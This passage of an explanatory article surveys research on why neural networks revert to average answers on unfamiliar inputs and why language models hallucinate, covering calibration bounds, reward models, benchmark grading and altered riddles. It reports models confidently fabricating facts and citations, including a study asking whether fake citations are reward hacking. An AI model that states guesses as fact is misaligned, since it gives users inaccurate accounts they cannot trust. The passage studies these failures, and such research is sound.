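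Kang and colleagues tested this with a small network for handwritten digits and a 20-layer one for the photographs in CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the average size of Wφ fell as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. So did the share of φ in the directions to which W responds most strongly. They also set the representation at a late layer to zero, so that only the network's constants contributed. The output was close to the optimal constant solution, both for a classifier and for a model that predicted rewards.

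The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They also appeared with and without normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network.

Other work finds that unfamiliar images often have small representations. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* describes a 2025 experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier that represented each image with only two numbers, so every image could be plotted as a point. Photographs of house numbers clustered near the origin.

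The pattern is not universal. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of representations in a pretrained image network violate the basic assumptions of detectors that rely on them. When the researchers halved the length of every unfamiliar image's representation in a network called SwinV2, a standard distance test accepted all the images as familiar.

Kang and colleagues also analysed the mechanism mathematically, for ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs into two classes. The analysis assumes infinitely small gradient steps and the loss e^(−y f(x)), where the label y is 1 or −1. Earlier work showed that such training favours the smallest weights that classify every example with a given margin. In a network that is deeper and wider than the task needs, these weights make each layer respond mainly to a single direction. An input whose representation has little or no component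 along that direction at any layer tends to produce a small output. Training inputs must have a component along it, because their outputs have to be large enough to meet the required margin.

The theorem gives only partial support. Its proof assumes that training finds the smallest weights overall, while the results it builds on guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring no first-order improvement. The bound on the output also includes a term that stays well above zero however deep the network is. The idea that OOD inputs usually miss the favoured direction is a hypothesis based on the measurements.

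Kang and colleagues also proved that if a network has a bias in its last layer, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. If 60 of these examples have the label 1 and 40 have the label −1, the bias favours the class labelled 1. The bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the balance of labels among these examples resembles the balance in the whole training set.

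### When outputs move away from the average

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered handwritten digits slightly in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss. The altered digits were further from the training distribution than ordinary ones, but the classifier's outputs for them were further from the constant answer, and their representations were larger at every layer.

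The other exception is the network that predicts age from portraits. Blurring the portraits moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away. The noise enlarged the representation, and the predicted ages went up. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

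In these cases, the result depends on whether the shift weakens or strengthens the features that the network uses. The forum post *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* similarly distinguishes between inputs from which a model can extract no relevant information and inputs whose features have extreme values.

The linear model with 99 examples can show both behaviours on queries far from the data. It returns 9.9 for a query at right angles to every example. For a query three times the input labelled 30, it returns 9.9 + 3 × 20.1 = 70.2, and the output keeps growing as the multiple increases.

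Rocha and colleagues measured outputs that grew without limit, and they attribute the difference from Kang and colleagues' results to differences between the networks. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers keep internal values bounded, and a distant input with many dimensions can leave little more than the bias to determine the output. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation lacks these restraints.

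Far from the training data, a network's probabilities return to the label frequencies only if the part of its scores that depends on the input shrinks. Bounded outputs are not enough, since the probabilities in Hein and colleagues' theorem are bounded but generally approach certainty about one class far from the data.

Normalisation does limit the growth of outputs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so if a larger input multiplies all the values by 100, the division removes that factor. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without normalisation, the average output over random initial weights grows without limit for some training sets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, this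 average stays bounded for every training set.

Small ReLU networks trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola behaved as the theory predicts. Their outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data without normalisation, but soon levelled off with it. The theorem limits the size of the output but does not determine where it settles, so the plateau need not be the mean label. Levelling off also gives wrong predictions when the target is a straight line.

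Layer normalisation helped in a test on proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. The predictions explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins with layer normalisation and 31% without it. For proteins below the threshold, the figures were about 60% with it and 58% without.

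Ziomek and colleagues also suggest that the number of dimensions matters because, in a space with very many dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. The kernel of a very wide ReLU network then has nearly the same value for all pairs, unless the inputs are very long. Every training example therefore counts almost equally, as in the linear example. Raw images fit this account only partly. Rubruck and colleagues found that nearly all the images in collections of digits, photographs and faces share a strong component.

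Equal weighting also appears in a result about tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labelled examples and a query, and predict without further training. They use attention, which weights each example by how well it matches the query. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) assumes that a query far from the table matches every example equally well. In an idealised model with one attention layer, all such queries then get the same prediction, so the model is no more accurate on them than a constant answer. The result depends on this assumption, because if a distant query matched one example much better than the rest, that example would dominate the prediction.

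Different methods can also behave differently on the same data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the heating load of buildings from their design. The training buildings had a glazing level of at most 25%. The test buildings had a level of 40%, and their true average heating load was 25.4 kWh per square metre.

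Models made of decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A group of five neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicted 21.9 with wider error bars, as it moved back towards the constant it assumes where it has no data. The networks did best because the trend continued, but these figures come from a single training run.

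### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

The strongest counter-evidence comes from tests that use confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with confidence thresholds that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. If classifiers always returned to the label frequencies, low confidence would have exposed most of these images. For images of striped textures, the test did no better than chance at separating them from familiar images.

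The result was similar for text. The researchers took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it examples from two other collections. More than 95% from one and 92% from the other passed. The first collection uses the same task with sentences from a different source, so the model may well have been right to be confident about many of its examples.

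These results are compatible with a trend towards the constant, because average confidence can fall a lot without most unfamiliar images failing the test. An unfamiliar image fails only if its confidence is lower than that of about 95% of familiar images. But the results also show that the trend doesn't reliably predict what a network will do on any single input. An input can be unfamiliar and still have the features that the network learned, as with the noisy portraits or the dogs that a network could hardly tell from cats.

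A method called outlier exposure directly trains a network to give every class equal probability on a collection of unfamiliar images, alongside its usual training on familiar ones. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found that the method improved detection of most kinds of new object. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should still have classified as usual.

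### Making abstention the average answer

Rocha and colleagues note that a return to the average can be more dangerous than unlimited growth, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible mid-range value. Whether it does harm depends on what the average answer is. Kang and colleagues used this dependence to make a model more cautious on unfamiliar inputs without training it on any such inputs.

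In the experiment, a model receives a CIFAR-10 photograph and can name one of the ten classes or abstain. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The model learns to predict the reward for each of the eleven choices, using squared error, and a rule then picks the choice with the highest predicted reward.

The optimal constant solution is the average reward for each choice. Any given class is correct for one photograph in ten, so its average reward is

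(1 × 1 + 9 × (−4)) / 10 = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a model whose predictions returned to these averages would abstain. A partial return can be enough. If the predicted reward for the best class moves in a straight line from +1 towards −3.5, it drops below zero after 22% of the distance.

As noise increased in photographs of cars, the model's predictions moved towards −3.5 for the classes and 0 for abstaining, as expected, and it abstained more often. A standard classifier trained with cross-entropy never abstained. Its training labels are always one of the ten classes, so its average answer is a 10% probability for each, and it still picks the most likely class.

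Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison on OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. The two approaches got similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model's advantage grew as the shift increased. The reward model also came fairly close to an upper bound they computed using a classifier with access to the shifted test data. They do not present it as the best method for deciding when to abstain.

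The standard classifier fails partly because of the rule that turns its probabilities into a choice. If it is right with probability p, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.8. A classifier that abstained below that threshold would also abstain more often as its probabilities fell towards 10%. The upper bound used a rule of this kind, after the researchers had corrected the classifier's probabilities on the shifted images. Without that correction, the classifier would still answer whenever it was confidently wrong.

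## Why language models give typical completions to unfamiliar queries

Given a request for the biography of someone who barely appears in the training data, a language model usually produces a fluent biography, with a birthplace, a university and a career that may all be wrong. The model has not learned the answer, but the form of the query still narrows down what text should come next. Language models therefore rarely revert to the optimal constant solution for all prompts, which is the frequency of each token across the training text and would produce mostly commas and words like "the".

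### The best guess from the recognisable part of a prompt

Next-token loss is a form of cross-entropy, so for each kind of context it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If "Oslo" comes next in three out of ten contexts of one kind, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.3 in those contexts.

Now suppose that a prompt has a part r that the model recognises, such as its format and topic, and a part u about which it has learned nothing, such as a name. The best prediction then averages over everything that u could be:

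P(y | r) = Σ P(u | r) P(y | r, u)

P(y | r) is how often y follows prompts that share r. On average over the training distribution, predicting P(y | r) never gives a higher loss than predicting the overall frequencies P(y), and it gives a lower loss whenever r carries any information about y.

A user might ask for the biography of a Norwegian chemist whose name never appears in the training data. Suppose that 30% of biographies of Norwegian chemists mention a degree from the University of Oslo, compared with 0.1% of all biographies. When Oslo is the correct answer, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, for a model that uses the nationality and profession, and about 6.9 for a model that ignores them. Training therefore favours the usual answer for Norwegian chemists, whoever the person is.

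Each detail the model generates becomes part of the prompt for the next. After "University of Oslo", a job at a Norwegian institute becomes more likely, so the details fit together and the biography sounds plausible. But if ten details each had an independent 30% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about six times in a million.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this default forming during training. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the lowest loss a model can reach on each attribute without learning about any individual, which is the entropy of that attribute's distribution. If 200 birthplaces were equally common, the entropy would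 be ln 200, or about 5.3.

The models reached this level very early and stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to learn who was born where only after that period. In the first phase, their predictions depended on the type of attribute and hardly at all on the name. They predicted cities after a phrase about birth and universities after a phrase about education, each as often as it occurred in the whole population.

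Once the models had learned about individuals, however, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. The models therefore learned to match the frequencies first, but frequency matching only roughly describes how they later handled new names.

Models can also combine partial cues when the prompt as a whole is unlike anything in training. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, tested small language models on sentence openings that end in a common but unexpected word, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared the models' next-word probabilities with those of two simpler predictors. A local predictor used only the last word, and a global one used everything except the last word. A weighted combination often matched the models much better than either predictor alone:

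log p = λ₁ log p_global + λ₂ log p_local − log Z

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula favours words that both cues support. Suppose the local predictor gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the global one gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. With both weights at ½, the combined probabilities are 31%, 38% and 31%, so the second word is the most probable, although neither predictor ranked it first.

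In English, the best combination weighted the two cues about equally, while in Finnish and Chinese it gave the global one more weight. In several cases, the combination predicted a model's behaviour almost as well as a second model trained on the same data from different initial weights. This is early evidence from small models, trained on only 20,000 sentences for English. Bau and Andreas also chose the cue weights using the same openings on which they measured the fit.

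### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of prompts with suitable responses. Some of these examples are unfamiliar, meaning that the response contains knowledge the model did not get from pretraining. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that these examples determine how the model later answers unfamiliar queries. Katie Kang also led the 2023 study of networks that return to a constant answer.

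For a familiar example, the pretrained network already links the question to its answer, which makes the example easy to fit. An unfamiliar example has no such link. Training can still lower the loss on it by teaching the model what kind of response unfamiliar examples tend to have. According to the hypothesis, the model's default is the distribution P that minimises

Σ ℓ(P, yᵢ)

with the sum taken over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples only. This is the optimal constant solution for that subset of the data.

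Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by testing the model before fine-tuning. For MMLU they used its loss on the correct letter, and for TriviaQA the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts.

In one MMLU training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. A second model, trained with evenly spread answers throughout, approached 25% for each letter. The uneven answers make it possible to distinguish a shift towards the answers to unfamiliar training questions from a shift towards the average of the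 whole training set. If half the training questions were unfamiliar, that average would be 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D.

The researchers trained three models on TriviaQA. They gave the first the correct answer to every training question, and it produced more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had equally many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and how often it gave that response did not depend on how familiar the question was. The labels therefore have to coincide with the gaps in a model's knowledge for it to learn to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions.

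With reinforcement learning, the default is the response with the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in the first scheme and 0 in the second. A random guess among four options has an average reward of

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

An answer that is right with probability p scores 5p − 3 on average. Abstaining scores −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second, so answering is better whenever p is above 0 under the first, but only when p is above 0.6 under the second. A guess on an unfamiliar question scores between −3 and 0 on average, which makes guessing the better default under the first scheme and abstaining the better default under the second. The fine-tuned models moved towards these defaults as questions became more unfamiliar.

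### Conservative reward models

Checking every response for accuracy during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the reward. Reward models can also receive unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The predictions for unfamiliar inputs moved towards 1 when the unfamiliar training examples contained only correct responses, and towards 0 when those examples contained only wrong ones.

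A reward model that scores uncertain details too high has a different effect from one that scores them too low. Suppose a detail has a 20% chance of being true, and the reward is +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Including the detail earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 on average, so the language model should leave it out. If the reward model errs high and gives the detail a positive score, training makes the language model more likely to invent similar details. If the reward model errs low, the main drawback is that the language model may leave out some true details.

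Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a conservative reward model that does not overestimate unfamiliar responses. They built it from Llama 2 7B and generated its training responses with the same pretrained model, so the same subjects were unfamiliar to the generator and the reward model. Responses about those subjects contained many errors and received mostly low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which could include correct facts that Llama 2 had never learned.

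They trained Llama 2 with both reward models to write biographies and summaries of films and books, and measured the share of stated facts that an automatic checker judged true.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

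Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model produced responses with at least as many true facts as those of the model only fine-tuned on example responses, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model without reinforcement learning described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy, a typical plot for such a title. The model trained with the conservative reward called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and closer to the truth, though the checker still marked "short films" as false.

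Kang and colleagues point out that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar queries, whereas many real queries are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single kind of task.

### Partial knowledge, forgetting and misleading associations

Later work treats familiarity as a matter of degree. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how well a model has learned each fact and adjusts the strength of training accordingly. It also trains the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge.

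Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make answers to familiar questions less accurate, which Kang and colleagues' hypothesis does not explain. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of facts the models already knew and facts they did not. Accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

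One possible cause is that the models learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. If so, the damage should not depend on what the new facts are about. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts about either realistic names or random strings of characters. The damage grew quickly with the number of facts when the names were realistic. For example, teaching a model that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings, the damage was close to zero, even after a million of them.

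The result fits the account of gradient descent in which an update for one input also changes the outputs for inputs with similar gradients. The researchers then added a penalty for moving away from the model's own earlier outputs, which reduced the fall in accuracy to about two points while the model still learned the new facts.

Training a model to abstain works better for some errors than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that do not. A Llama model trained to refuse questions that produce the second type of error refused 82% of new ones, because these questions have similar internal representations. Training on the first type generalised poorly, and led the model to refuse only 23.5% of questions of the second type.

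Models can make errors of this kind even when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models often choose wrongly between two scientists despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts.

### How often a calibrated model must be wrong

A statistical argument gives a minimum for how often models make false statements when they lack an answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that the model is calibrated, in the sense that statements it generates with a given probability occur equally often, on average, in the language it was trained on.

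Their bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. This share, 20%, is a good estimate of the probability that the next mention will be of a new person. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

A calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

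Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose prompt appears once with an answer, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt allows. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

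where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For a calibrated model with s = 20%, E = 364 and ten billion examples, the minimum is 19.3%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so no much higher minimum is possible in this setting.

They derive a more general bound by using the language model to classify statements as valid or wrong. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E possible errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E.

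It can make two kinds of mistake. Each error that it accepts as valid has a probability above 1/E, so the share of errors it accepts is no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them. It can also reject valid statements, because their probability is too low. If the model is calibrated, it generates low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training distribution. Some of those are errors. The rest are valid, and if there are V valid statements in all, their probabilities add up to at most V/E. Adding the two parts gives

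error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the last two terms are small, the model generates errors at least 20% of the time. A model whose probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones will generate false statements.

In the paper's example of a typical completion, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers had the requested format but were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

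The bound from facts seen once does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications are mentioned in several places, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent references. Developers can also give up the calibration that pretrained models have. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated.

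*Innovation* (2026) points out that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A true discovery would therefore count as a hallucination.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found a related trade-off without assuming calibration. For most collections of possible languages, a model that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language cannot eventually generate all the remaining valid strings without also generating invalid ones. It can avoid errors by narrowing its output, but then it misses much of the language. If the model also sees examples of invalid strings, it can avoid errors and still cover the whole language, which supports using negative feedback after pretraining.

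Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. They were responding to a different argument, from computability theory, which shows that any language model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can have a tiny total probability. Their result is consistent with the bound for facts seen once, because it assumes enough data, while the bound applies to facts that the data barely cover.

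### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

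They propose stating a confidence target t in each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Kang and colleagues' second reward scheme works the same way. Its penalty is 1.5 times its reward, which corresponds to a target of 0.6.

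Kang and colleagues showed that rewards and labels can make "I don't know" the most likely sequence of tokens after an unfamiliar question. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model does not choose between answering and abstaining, because it only ever computes the next token, so incentives could change the style of its output but not whether it generates something. This describes the computation correctly, but a model also generates "I don't know" by computing the next token, so incentives can still affect whether it gives that response.

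It is harder to establish whether actual training has taught models to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared versions of the same open-weight models from different stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with this further training, but not in the three pretrained models in the original comparison. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. Naboulsi expected that if models had learned to fabricate because it was rewarded, the increase would be largest on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. He concludes that rewards may be responsible, but that instruction-following alone could produce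 the same results. When a prompt asks for sources, the typical completion is a list of sources, whether or not the model has learned of any that fit.

### A default refusal in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how groups of internal features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found features that promote a refusal to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the refusal. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name is familiar. When the question uses the invented name Michael Batkin, the refusal features stay active.

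When the researchers then artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model stopped refusing the question about Batkin. It consistently said that he played chess, which is the kind of answer the question called for.

The same thing can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. This evidence comes from a few prompts in one model and relies on a simplified copy of the network, but the interventions make it stronger than correlational evidence.

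The default refusal is consistent with Kang and colleagues' hypothesis. If fine-tuning pairs unfamiliar names with refusals, refusing becomes the typical completion for an unfamiliar name. This explanation does not cover questions where only part of the required knowledge is missing.

### How preference training and sampling narrow the output

When many answers are acceptable, a model can give the most typical one too often. In preference training, raters compare responses, and developers adjust the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss of variety to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better.

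The effect follows from the usual objective in preference training, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model gives a response y the probability π₀(y), the best new probability is proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. Suppose that raters add a bonus of α ln π₀(y) for typical text. For responses of equal quality, the new probability is then proportional to

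π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α/β = 2, the exponent is 3, so three equally good responses that start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. A smaller β strengthens the effect because it lets the model move further from its starting point.

Sampling can sharpen the output again. Many programs sample at a temperature T, which means they raise each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens become 69% and 31%.

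Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several responses with their probabilities restored some variety. The typical answer to a request for one joke is a common joke, but the typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes includes several different ones.

Different models often give similar answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the responses compared time to either a river or a weaver. These models come from different developers, but their training data overlap and their training methods are similar, so the same completions are typical for all of them.

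### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Recent models answer more questions correctly, but they still guess. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described earlier in 2026. On 100Q-Hard, a set of factual questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly without web search, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. It expressed uncertainty on 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong, so it expressed uncertainty on only about a third of the questions it did not answer correctly. These questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

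The score on this test is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so about half of the additional answers were correct.

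Other system cards report mixed progress. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but it found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that the model was unsure of.

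## When an altered problem gets the answer to the familiar one

Language models can make confident errors on familiar-looking problems as well as on unfamiliar facts. When a query closely resembles a well-known example but needs a different answer, the model may give the answer to the well-known example.

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still says the horse is called Friday has answered the original riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses these two versions to introduce its study of such errors.

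### A similarity score dominated by wording

In this wording the question has 20 words, and the two versions differ in one. Suppose a predictor lets every stored example vote for its own kind of answer, with weight e^(−m), where m is the number of words in the query that the example lacks. For the Monday version, the original riddle lacks only "Monday", so its weight is e^(−1), or 0.37. An ordinary question such as "What day is it three days after Friday?" lacks 16 of the 20 words, so its weight is about 10⁻⁷. A thousand such questions have a combined weight of about 0.0001, far less than the riddle's, so the predictor gives the riddle's answer about the horse.

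The predictor would do better if its score also depended on whether the story contradicts itself. If a mismatch on this point counts as c extra missing words, the riddle's weight falls to e^(−1−c). The thousand ordinary questions together outweigh it once c exceeds about 8.1, so this one logical difference has to count as much as about eight missing words.

Gradient descent can produce the same effect in language models, even though they do not count words. Training on the riddle raises the probability of the horse answer for every input with a similar gradient. That includes the Monday version, unless the network's representation separates possible stories from impossible ones. The code models that failed to distinguish patched functions from vulnerable ones had the same problem. If the representation mostly reflects wording, a warning based on distance from the training data would not help,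 because the altered problem would be very close to a training example.

### Thirty riddles and their altered versions

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each, so that a literal reading gave the answer. They put all 60 questions to nine language models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. No model used extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three riddles and three altered questions with no time limit.

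The models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly, but 50.7% of the altered questions. People did better on the altered questions, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the riddles. Of the models' errors on altered questions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. People looked for one in 11.6% of their answers to these questions.

The marking was lenient. In the cowboy pair the study used, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and saying that Sunday was the horse and Monday the day also counted as correct. Stricter marking produced the same overall pattern.

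To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly, next to its accuracy.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
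| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, but comparing individual riddles is more informative. When a model recalled a riddle one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise get either version right half the time would get the riddle right 59% of the time and the altered version 43% of the time. General ability or clear wording should help with both versions, so the opposite effects are good evidence that the models were retrieving stored answers.

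But recalling a riddle does not make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it mostly read the altered questions literally, as they required. It treated them as trick questions in only about 3% of its answers, compared with about 78% for Opus.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the other models behaved sensibly, because expecting a trick gives the best average result if nearly every riddle-like question in the training data has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick. The objection does explain how training could produce this habit, just as training leads models to give a typical birthplace for a chemist they don't know. But unlike the question about the chemist's birthplace, the altered riddle contains everything needed to answer it.

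### Changing the logic and changing the wording

A model might fail an altered question because the question is hard for it, whatever it has memorised. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by separating the wording from the logic. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial. For 64 of these, they also wrote a version with the same trivial logic in a new setting.

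One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts changes by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons match, the other two counts are both zero, so the difference between those two must have started as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

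The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Every model did better on the reworded problems than on the ones that kept the puzzle's wording. Since the logic was the same, the familiar wording must account for at least some of the errors.

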